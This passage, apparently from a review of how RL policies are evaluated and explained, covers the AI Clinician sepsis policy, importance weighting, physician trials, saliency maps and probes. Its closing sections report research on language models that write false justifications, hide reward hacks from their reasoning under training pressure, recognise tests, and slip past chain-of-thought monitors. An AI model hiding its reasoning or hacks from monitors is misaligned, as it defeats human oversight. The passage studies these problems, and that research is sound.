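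The researchers compared the policy with physicians' treatment in a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. Physicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The physicians' dose was very close to the recommended dose 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% of the time for fluid. In many of the vasopressor matches, presumably, the physician gave none and the policy recommended none.

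Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses had matched the recommendations. This doesn't show that following the recommendations would have saved the others. Patients who respond well to ordinary treatment may be easier to dose and less likely to die, and physicians may try unusual doses on patients who are already getting worse.

### Judging a policy from old records

A better method would ask what would have happened if the policy had chosen every dose. Importance weighting tries to estimate this by giving more weight to patients whose physicians happened to do what the policy would have done. In its simplest form, patient $i$ gets the weight

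$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{phys}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the policy would take the action $a_t$ that the patient actually received in state $s_t$, and the bottom is the probability that physicians would take it. The product runs over all the steps of the treatment. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns $G_i$:

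$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the policy always gives the same dose in a given state, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time the physician does anything else. The estimate then uses only patients whose treatment followed the policy throughout, and their number falls quickly as the policy departs from normal practice. If physicians match the policy with the same probability at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, the expected number of such patients is 17,083 multiplied by that probability to the tenth power.

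| Chance of a match at each step | Share of records that match throughout | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 5,960 |
| 70% | 2.8% | about 480 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | about 17 |

The evidence is thus weakest for the policies that would change treatment most. The estimate for a policy that mostly copies physicians rests on thousands of patients, compared with 17 for a policy that disagrees with them half the time. At a 50% match rate, only one patient would remain after 14 steps, about the average length of a record in this data. More data helps, but the 79,073 admissions in the separate test would still leave only 77 patients after ten steps at that rate.

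Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but changes little in the example. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and each mismatch multiplies it by (0.01/24)/0.5 = 0.0008. A patient with one mismatch therefore has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient with none. About 167 patients would have exactly one mismatch, and their combined weight would be less than a tenth of the weight of one fully matching patient.

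Real decisions are not independent. A stable patient who needs no drugs may be treated as the policy recommends at every step, so the number of matching records is probably higher than the example suggests. But those patients are not typical, and their outcomes provide little evidence about the cases where the policy would have changed the treatment.

### The published criticisms

By this method, the AI Clinician looked much better than physicians. In the separate hospitals, the median estimate of average return was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the physicians, on a scale from −100 (every patient died) to 100 (every patient survived). Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced that the system's decisions matched or beat those of doctors 98% of the time, although nobody had yet treated a patient on its advice.

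These figures overstate how certain the estimated advantage was. The researchers built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its value. They also tried 500 models of how physicians behave, because the weights depend on that behaviour. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for physicians with only 66.4% of these behaviour models.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. One objection was that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than physicians in most of their runs. Because this policy would be disastrous for very ill patients, its high score suggested that the scoring method rewards policies for matching the treatment of healthy ones. The system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment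 strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than physicians give.

This reply rules out the crudest form of the problem, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's higher doses were typical of patients who might receive them. A physician would want to know whether to follow the advice when the two policies differ, but the developers themselves wrote that "little inference can be drawn" in those cases, whichever policy made the better choice.

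The critics also considered four-hour steps too slow for a patient whose blood pressure is falling. The developers accepted that the steps were coarse but argued that doctors often pursue good short-term readings even when this makes survival less likely. The critics' most striking example, a patient whose low blood pressure went untreated for hours, came from their own model and a much smaller group of patients, so it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. The original paper acknowledged a problem that may matter more. The records dated laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the system sometimes used results that physicians didn't have yet.

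In their reply, the developers defended the system's safety by noting that it seldom recommends unheard-of treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended action, but in the other 237, at most 5% had. When a patient's treatment matches one of these rarer recommendations, their weight in the estimate is multiplied by about 20 or more, so one or two survivors can dominate the result. The developers describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

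### Looking for dangerous recommendations

One way to make unfamiliar advice safer is to define in advance what counts as dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure
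- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure who probably lacks fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much

Across 984,269 decision points, physicians made one of these hazardous choices 21,489 times. The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times, about 6% less often. After the researchers retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, it would have made 18,929, or 12% fewer than physicians.

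These are modest improvements, and the comparison with physicians isn't entirely fair. Most of the physicians' hazardous choices were of the first kind, but they made that choice in more than half of the cases of low blood pressure. Some probably had good reasons. They may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records also include some dying patients whose physicians had stopped active treatment, and the system could have learned from those decisions without any information about the reason for them.

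The same study estimated the original policy's value at 99.5 and the physicians' at 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, these figures would mean that almost no patients die under the policy and about half die under physicians. Neither rate is plausible, because about 19% of the patients in the original data died within 90 days. The estimates are probably better evidence that the method can be unreliable than that the policy is good.

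Checking advice against a list of hazards can catch departures from expert practice that experts already recognise as harmful, but it will miss a harmful dose that nobody thought to list. Departures that pass the check aren't necessarily beneficial either.

### How physicians used the advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how 86 intensive-care doctors responded to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Because the study used the system's actual doses, it is the clearest test of RL advice among the physician experiments described here. Each doctor used a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, four of them for practice. Depending on the case, the doctor saw the patient's data either alone or alongside the doses that other doctors had given similar patients,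 the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a short explanation.

The advice changed what doctors prescribed. Doctors who saw the AI dose prescribed fluid at a rate that differed, on average, by 90 ml an hour from what doctors usually prescribed without it. The difference was 85 ml an hour when the dose came with an explanation and 70 ml an hour when doctors saw their peers' doses, though the 70 ml difference was not statistically significant. Neither a doctor's attitude to AI nor their years of experience reliably predicted how closely they followed the advice.

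The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group the algorithm had assigned them to. Adding it didn't make the advice more influential, and doctors who called the explanations useful didn't follow the advice more closely. Some doctors said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Any system that finds patterns physicians have missed faces this problem, because an accurate explanation of such a pattern may sound wrong to them. When it does, they can't base their trust on reasoning they recognise as sound, which is Jacovi and colleagues' second source of trust.

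The experiment shows that RL advice influences doctors, but it doesn't show whether the advice improved their prescriptions, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient. Doctors also do more than accept or reject advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians used a system based on the AI Clinician to make treatment decisions for patients from real records. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, they mostly ignored the system, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it.

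Festor and colleagues ran a more realistic test at a simulated bedside. Thirty-eight physicians each examined six cases on a mannequin, with a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed doses, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers made up all the recommendations, including two deliberately unsafe ones for each physician, and the explanations imitated those of an RL system.

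Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose. In a hospital, that request would probably have prevented the dose if a senior colleague was available. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change each physician's mind, and two of the 38, both junior, agreed to let the dose go ahead.

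Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians who had usable eye-tracking data. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation rather than the explanations, although the group was too small to rule out a difference in how often they looked at the explanations. In the bedside study, physicians didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation. They seem to have judged the dose mainly by comparing it with the one they already had in mind.

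The researchers had made the unsafe doses in this experiment extreme, so a physician who stopped any dose far from their own prescription would have caught most of them without knowing why they were dangerous. The same physician would also have stopped a better dose that differed just as much from their own.

### The October 2026 experiment

The largest of these experiments used advice that departed less from expert practice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical-care physicians on difficult written cases drawn from real patients. Each physician made decisions on four to six cases and had AI advice for all but one.

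The advice came from a neural network that had learned to recognise similar patients by reconstructing records the researchers had partly corrupted. For each case, it found 100 similar patients, grouped them by the treatment they had received and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. This was not RL, because the network wasn't trained on a reward and didn't plan ahead over a series of treatments. The researchers used importance weighting and a reward function only to evaluate it on old records.

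On those records, the system did better than physicians overall. In two kinds of complex case, its estimated value was slightly below theirs, and its advantage was significantly smaller than in other cases. The average over all patients did not show this weakness, which occurred in cases where a physician might most want advice.

Five experienced specialists rated every possible treatment for the six written cases without seeing the AI's output. The researchers called a decision optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. They also estimated how often physicians would have made an optimal decision if they had always followed the advice.

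| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation scored 56.3%, far above the 31.8% that its quality alone would suggest. This gap mainly shows that they didn't follow it blindly. Someone who ignored it would be expected to score about 47.1%, and the gain of nine percentage points over that figure wasn't statistically significant. The only significant difference between groups was that physicians with a single recommendation did better than those with a list of options to avoid.

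The physicians often adapted the advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen it. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so the advised physicians don't appear to have been good at judging when to accept a recommendation outright. But when the advice was poor, they tended to move to a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. When it was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did.

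In the cases with poor advice, treatments close to the recommended one were much better than more distant ones, which may explain how physicians did well with a weak adviser. In one case, many physicians chose to add a vasopressor only if fluid failed, a conditional plan that the system could not recommend. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result. With only six cases, the pattern could depend on whether the best treatment happened to lie next to the recommended one. The pattern is still a reason to record how physicians change advice, since counting only acceptances would have classed these useful changes as rejections.

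### Telling good departures from bad ones

Physicians in these studies could usually spot an extreme dose. When the departure was less obvious, they followed good and poor recommendations about equally often, but partly compensated by adapting the poor ones. None of the studies tested whether physicians could recognise advice that was better than expert practice. The bedside recommendations were invented to be either acceptable or dangerous, and the 2026 experiment used a panel of experts as its standard, so a treatment better than any the panel would have chosen would have counted as a mistake.

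The system's value could depend heavily on whether physicians can tell helpful departures from harmful ones. In the example of 100 decisions, suppose physicians stop 83% of the 10 harmful departures and 29% of the 20 helpful ones, the rates at which they stopped unsafe and safe advice in the bedside simulation. They then accept 14.2 helpful departures and 1.7 harmful ones, for a net gain of 12.5 decisions, compared with 10 if they always followed the advice. But if helpful departures look as strange as harmful ones and physicians stop 83% of both, they accept only 3.4 helpful departures and 1.7 harmful ones. The net gain falls to 1.7, even though physicians still catch most of the system's errors.

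A physician is unlikely to learn from bedside experience whether an unfamiliar recommendation helps patients. If following it cut the death rate from 20% to 18%, a physician who did so for 50 patients would expect nine deaths instead of ten, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A randomised trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and it would show only whether the policy was better on average. Finding out which of its departures from usual practice helped would require many more patients, because researchers would have to compare outcomes separately for each kind of disagreement.

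## Looking inside a policy

If patient outcomes can't show which unfamiliar recommendations help, a physician might try to judge them by the reasons behind them. Introspection means finding out why a policy acts as it does, either by examining its internals or by having it report on itself. Unlike a track record, a reason also applies to situations that haven't come up yet. For example, an engineer who knows that a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle can predict that the agent will fail when that paddle is hidden.

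Researchers can test a proposed reason for an agent's behaviour by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Many published explanations of RL agents have never been tested this way.

### Why one decision is hard to explain

A policy's actions are harder to explain than the labels a program gives to photographs, because the rewards for those actions may come much later. The labelling program makes one decision at a time, anyone can check the label against the photograph, and an explanation only has to show which part of the photograph led to the label. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training passes credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it, so an important action may bring no immediate reward. A trained agent may have a value for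 each action, but it has no record of how that value came about.

The value also combines delay and risk into one number, although a supervisor would want to see them separately. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain reward of 10 at $t=3$ is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A 90% chance of the same reward at $t=2$ is worth 0.9 × 0.9² × 10, which is also 7.29. An engineer who reads "7.29" inside the network can't tell whether the agent is taking the slower, safer option or the faster, riskier one.

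There is usually no labelled right answer either. Several actions may be equally good, and one that looks wrong may be the best available, as Move 37 was. An action may also depend on what the agent expects to happen later, which doesn't appear in its current input. If the network has a memory, the action may depend partly on earlier inputs too. Highlighting part of the current screen can therefore explain only part of the agent's choice.

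### Blurring the screen

Saliency maps are the most common way to examine an agent that plays from images. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made them by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. They chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square would add a new object to the picture, whereas blurring a ball mainly makes its position less certain.

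Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The network gives each action a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of raw scores, with earlier frames left unchanged, the saliency of the spot is

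$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose a Pong agent's scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1, so the saliency there is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. Blurring an empty corner changes only the second score, to 0.4, so the saliency there is 0.005. The map would be bright at the ball and dark in the corner. The researchers tested a spot every five pixels in each direction, which required about 256 blurred copies of each 80-by-80 frame.

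A bright spot marks an area where blurring changes the scores, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the ball's position, its speed or something else nearby. Blurring also produces screens that the game never would, so the network's response to them may reveal little about normal play.

Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to revise their ideas about several agents. One Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent was lining up the shot, the map was bright at its own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even at the ball. They concluded that it had memorised a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game always responds the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it by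 making the game less predictable.

The researchers also used the maps to find faults. Some agents that were bad at Ms. Pac-Man responded to the corridors they had cleared but not to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. People know without being told that being caught is bad, but the agents had little to learn this from.

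### The hint pixels

To test whether the maps could identify agents that were right for the wrong reasons, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained such agents. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games and trained agents to copy a strong expert agent's moves. The brightness of the pixels indicated the expert's most likely move, except in a control set, where the pixels were random and the agents had to use the game itself.

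After three million frames, every agent matched or beat the researchers' human benchmark. The researchers could not tell the cheating agents from the others by watching them play. However, the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games and showed the cheating agents responding strongly to the hint pixels.

This experiment is good evidence that a map can reveal a difference that people miss when they watch an agent play. But it was an easy case, because the researchers knew which cue to look for and it was in a corner of the screen where nothing else happened. A real shortcut may involve an object that any sensible player would also look at, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, and a bright spot there would not look suspicious. The agents also learned by imitating an expert, not from reward, so the experiment shows that the method works on game-playing networks but not how often RL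 produces such shortcuts.

### Changing the game to test the map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to interpret what agents were doing. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

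They then tested three explanations of their own, based on maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The researchers used versions of the games that let them move objects directly, so the games could have produced the altered screens.

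| Explanation suggested by the maps | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to aim at tunnels | They moved the bricks, and the tunnel with them, sideways | Saliency at the tunnel fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right |
| The agent uses the displayed score to find its way | They reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but saliency at the score hardly changed |
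| The agent watches for enemies close to it | They moved enemies closer and further away | Saliency at the enemies hardly changed |

The third explanation had looked right to people watching the maps, but when the researchers measured 1,000 frames, they found no meaningful link between an enemy's distance and its saliency. In the second case, the map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, which got worse when the score was altered. But the map looked much the same whether play got slightly worse or much worse, so nobody could have used it to predict the size of the effect.

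The results don't prove that every explanation was false. For the tunnel, Atrey and colleagues measured whether the bright spot on the saliency map moved with it, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels in any position even if its saliency map varied. The researchers also tested only one training algorithm. Neither limitation affects their conclusion that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

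### Where agents and people look

A saliency map is easier to interpret when there is another map to compare it with. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the saliency maps of PPO agents with the eye movements of expert players in six Atari games. The experts played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look carefully. Because agents reach situations that experts avoid, the researchers trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look on any screen.

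The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it. The agents' scores and this correlation rose closely together during training. The maps of agents trained from different random starts correlated with one another at 0.924, far more than with the predicted human gaze. But the 0.320 correlation overstates the difference between agents and people, because the gaze-predicting network correlated with real eye movements at only 0.562, and people can keep track of things without looking at them.

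The researchers also collected 100 frames from just before the agents lost a life in each of five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play, and the agents missed things a person would have looked at, such as an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze just before a failure. In one frame, a Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost much as a person would and then ran into it. In these two games, a supervisor who trusted an agent because its map resembled human gaze would have trusted it more just before it failed.

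The researchers varied the discount factor and found that this changed the agents' maps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Breakout agent responded mainly to the ball, but with 0.9999 it responded to the number of lives left, which matters only much later. The designers' choice of discount factor therefore affects which parts of the screen an agent relies on, as well as which route it prefers.

### Attention during training

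Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed much of Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They added up the saliency within each object and averaged it over a fixed set of screens, rather than interpreting single pictures. They followed these totals through training, then changed the game to see whether the totals predicted anything.

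In Breakout, four algorithms first shifted their attention, in this sense, from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, DQN and QR-DQN gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while A2C and PPO gave about 20%. Someone looking only at scores would have missed this split, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all of their score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which no algorithm relied on much, had no measurable effect on any of them. These results matched the maps, and most of the earlier claims lacked this kind of test. The effect of a colour change depends on whether the agent relies on the recoloured object, so PPO isn't generally safe from such changes. In Boxing,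 recolouring the player's boxer ruined PPO's score.

A second experiment used Pong with two balls. One group of agents earned nothing for hitting the second ball, but their maps still showed some attention to it. When these agents could hit only one ball, they sometimes chose the worthless one. In a third experiment, a simulated arm with muscles learned to press coloured buttons, and it relied more on sensing its own position than on vision. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. Consistent with this, agents trained with buttons that moved paid more attention to the buttons. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons after training agents with fixed ones.

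### Statistics from the agent's own history

A saliency map needs an image, or at least an input whose parts have a meaning. Sequeira and Gervasio's method works with any input, because it uses a log of what happened. The log counts how often the agent visited each state, which actions it took there and what followed. From these counts, a program estimates the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$:

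$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n(s, a, s')}{n(s, a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is how many of those times led to $s'$. The program combines these figures with the agent's value estimates to pick out moments a person might want to see. These include very common and very rare situations, and those where the agent's choice of action is consistent or erratic.

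Suppose a delivery robot has encountered a clear corridor 4,000 times and chosen "forward" 98% of the time, but has encountered a wet ramp only 12 times and split its choices almost evenly among three actions. The wet ramp deserves a supervisor's attention. The supervisor needs the number of encounters as well as the percentages, because an estimated success rate of 100% could be based on just two attempts.

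The method is useful for rare situations that tests tend to miss, provided the agent has met them at least once. But the moments it selects only describe the agent's experience and, as Sequeira and Gervasio say, do not explain its choices. The method also depends on recognising when a state has occurred before. Two camera images are almost never identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same situation, and a poor grouping could hide the wet ramp by counting it as an ordinary slope.

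### Policies written as rules

Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by making the policy itself readable, as with the decision tree that exposed the SCoBots' paddle shortcut in Pong. Readers can follow a tree from input to action directly, instead of inferring the link from blurred pictures.

A decision tree can still be too large to understand as a whole. If each action depends on ten yes-or-no tests, a person can follow any single decision in ten steps, but the full tree may contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Following single decisions may be enough for an accident investigator who has to explain one, but it may not be enough for a supervisor who has to predict the next.

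Another approach is to train a neural network first and then train a tree to copy it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) with a method called VIPER, which gives extra weight to critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. Copying the network badly does little harm in a state where the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.9, but it can do a lot where they are worth 10 and 0. Because the resulting trees were fairly simple, mathematical software could check properties such as whether a controller for a simplified Pong would ever miss the ball.

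Such a proof applies to the tree, not to the network it came from. If the two disagree in 2% of situations, those may be the unusual ones. An owner who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance.

A readable form doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation either. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a method that turns a network with memory into a finite-state machine, a diagram of numbered states connected by arrows. The diagram can show that the policy repeats a cycle, but it is hard to work out what "state 7" means. The AI Clinician's readable table of doses had a similar problem.

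### Plans and concepts inside networks

Some researchers look for a particular idea inside a network that nobody designed to be readable. They usually start with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the idea from the network's internal numbers. If $h$ is the list of those numbers at some layer, the probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to examples. A probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test that, researchers can add a multiple of $w$ to $h$ while the agent is acting:

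$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If the network uses the information, the agent should now behave as though the idea were true.

The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by RL without any built-in planning program. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later step onto it and which way it would later push a box off it. Together, these predictions mapped the agent's intended route, which the network revised as it computed. The researchers could steer the agent onto a different route, even a worse one, by altering the network's internal numbers to represent that route.

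This shows that the network represents a plan and that the plan influences its actions. It also addresses the problem that the reason for an action may lie in an expected future, because the researchers could read that future before it happened. However, Sokoban makes this unusually easy because the board is a grid, the network's layers have the same layout, and the researchers knew what a plan would look like.

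*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) explains why the agent sometimes walks in circles in difficult positions before doing anything useful. The network computes a little more at every step, so pacing gives it extra time to work out a solution. This odd behaviour therefore has a purpose, whereas the A2C agent's trips to the corner in Invest apparently had none.

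The evidence on chess is broader but weaker on causation. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess through self-play (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). They found many, and showed when in training and in which layers each one appeared. AlphaZero therefore has more in common with human players than its training might suggest. But the probes show only that these concepts can be read from the network, not that AlphaZero uses them to choose moves.

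A probe for human concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for those by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered. They searched for a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers such that

$$v \cdot h_{\text{chosen}} \ge v \cdot h_{\text{rejected}}$$

at each step along the two lines. They kept only directions that seemed new compared with human games and whose example positions helped a weaker version of AlphaZero learn to choose the same moves. The teaching test shows that the examples share a pattern that another program can learn. It doesn't prove that the pattern was AlphaZero's reason for playing as it did, and nobody can be sure of having found all such patterns.

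### Written reasoning as evidence

RL-trained language models seem much easier to read, because many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. This text becomes input for each word that follows, so it can affect what the model does. But the network also does a lot of computation between words, and nothing guarantees that all of it appears in the text.

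Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how complete models' written reasoning is by slipping hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

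The researchers added the hint and saw the answer change, so the experiment establishes a cause. But a model can fail to mention a cause without hiding it. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who argue that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A figure of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the other 75% of the reasoning was invented.

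Another test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models were mostly robust to such changes, although changes of style affected them and the alterations made their reasoning less efficient. The models may have noticed the planted errors and corrected them, which would mean they were using the text, or they may have reached their answers partly without it. Robustness alone doesn't show which of these happened.

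Models seem to be bad at deliberately disguising their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they did far better when the instruction applied to the final answer. RL on tasks with checkable answers reduced models' control over their reasoning by a factor of more than ten, so ordinary RL doesn't appear to teach this skill.

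Not all models share this weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. The ability to disguise reasoning therefore has to be measured for each model, like most other properties that affect trust.

### When training acts on the reasoning

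Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

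Over the same period, the solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, silent hacks quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Counting telltale words to track hacking would have shown a 61% improvement even as hacking got worse.

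In a comparable Google run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the silence was probably caused by direct pressure on the reasoning rather than by further training alone. Google avoids training models against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

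Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, describes models that lost reward if their final output admitted a certain kind of cheating. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, which was not penalised. Developers routinely train models on their responses to users, so some of this pressure may be hard to avoid.

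A model's reasoning can still reveal things that its actions don't. Exame reports that OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for signs that they suspected they were being tested. In one test, this suspicion appeared in between 57% and 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. An owner relying on that test therefore has reason to worry that the models behaved differently because they recognised it. A model may also have suspected a test without mentioning it, so the true figures could be higher.

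Seeing more of a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of records is not public. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that a closely related model was inclined to accept. But researchers have also found tasks where reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems it would otherwise have missed. A cautious supervisor could use two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and investigate whenever either flags a problem.

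## Whether explanations and warnings help people know when to rely on an agent

An explanation or monitor is useful to a supervisor only if it leads to better decisions about when to step in. Researchers who test explanations of RL agents on people look for up to three outcomes: people say they trust the agent more, predict its behaviour better, or rely on it in the right cases, leaving it alone when it will succeed and taking over when it will fail. Each outcome can occur without the others. Learning why an agent fails may give someone good reason to trust it less, and people who can predict its next move may not know whether that move is good.

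Many studies measure only stated trust or prediction, though some use names that suggest a broader measure. *ReShap* (2026) describes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch clips of an agent's original policy and a more readable version, then rate their trust in each on a five-point scale. These ratings measure how people perceive the two versions, but not whether they rely on either one when they should.

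### Critical states

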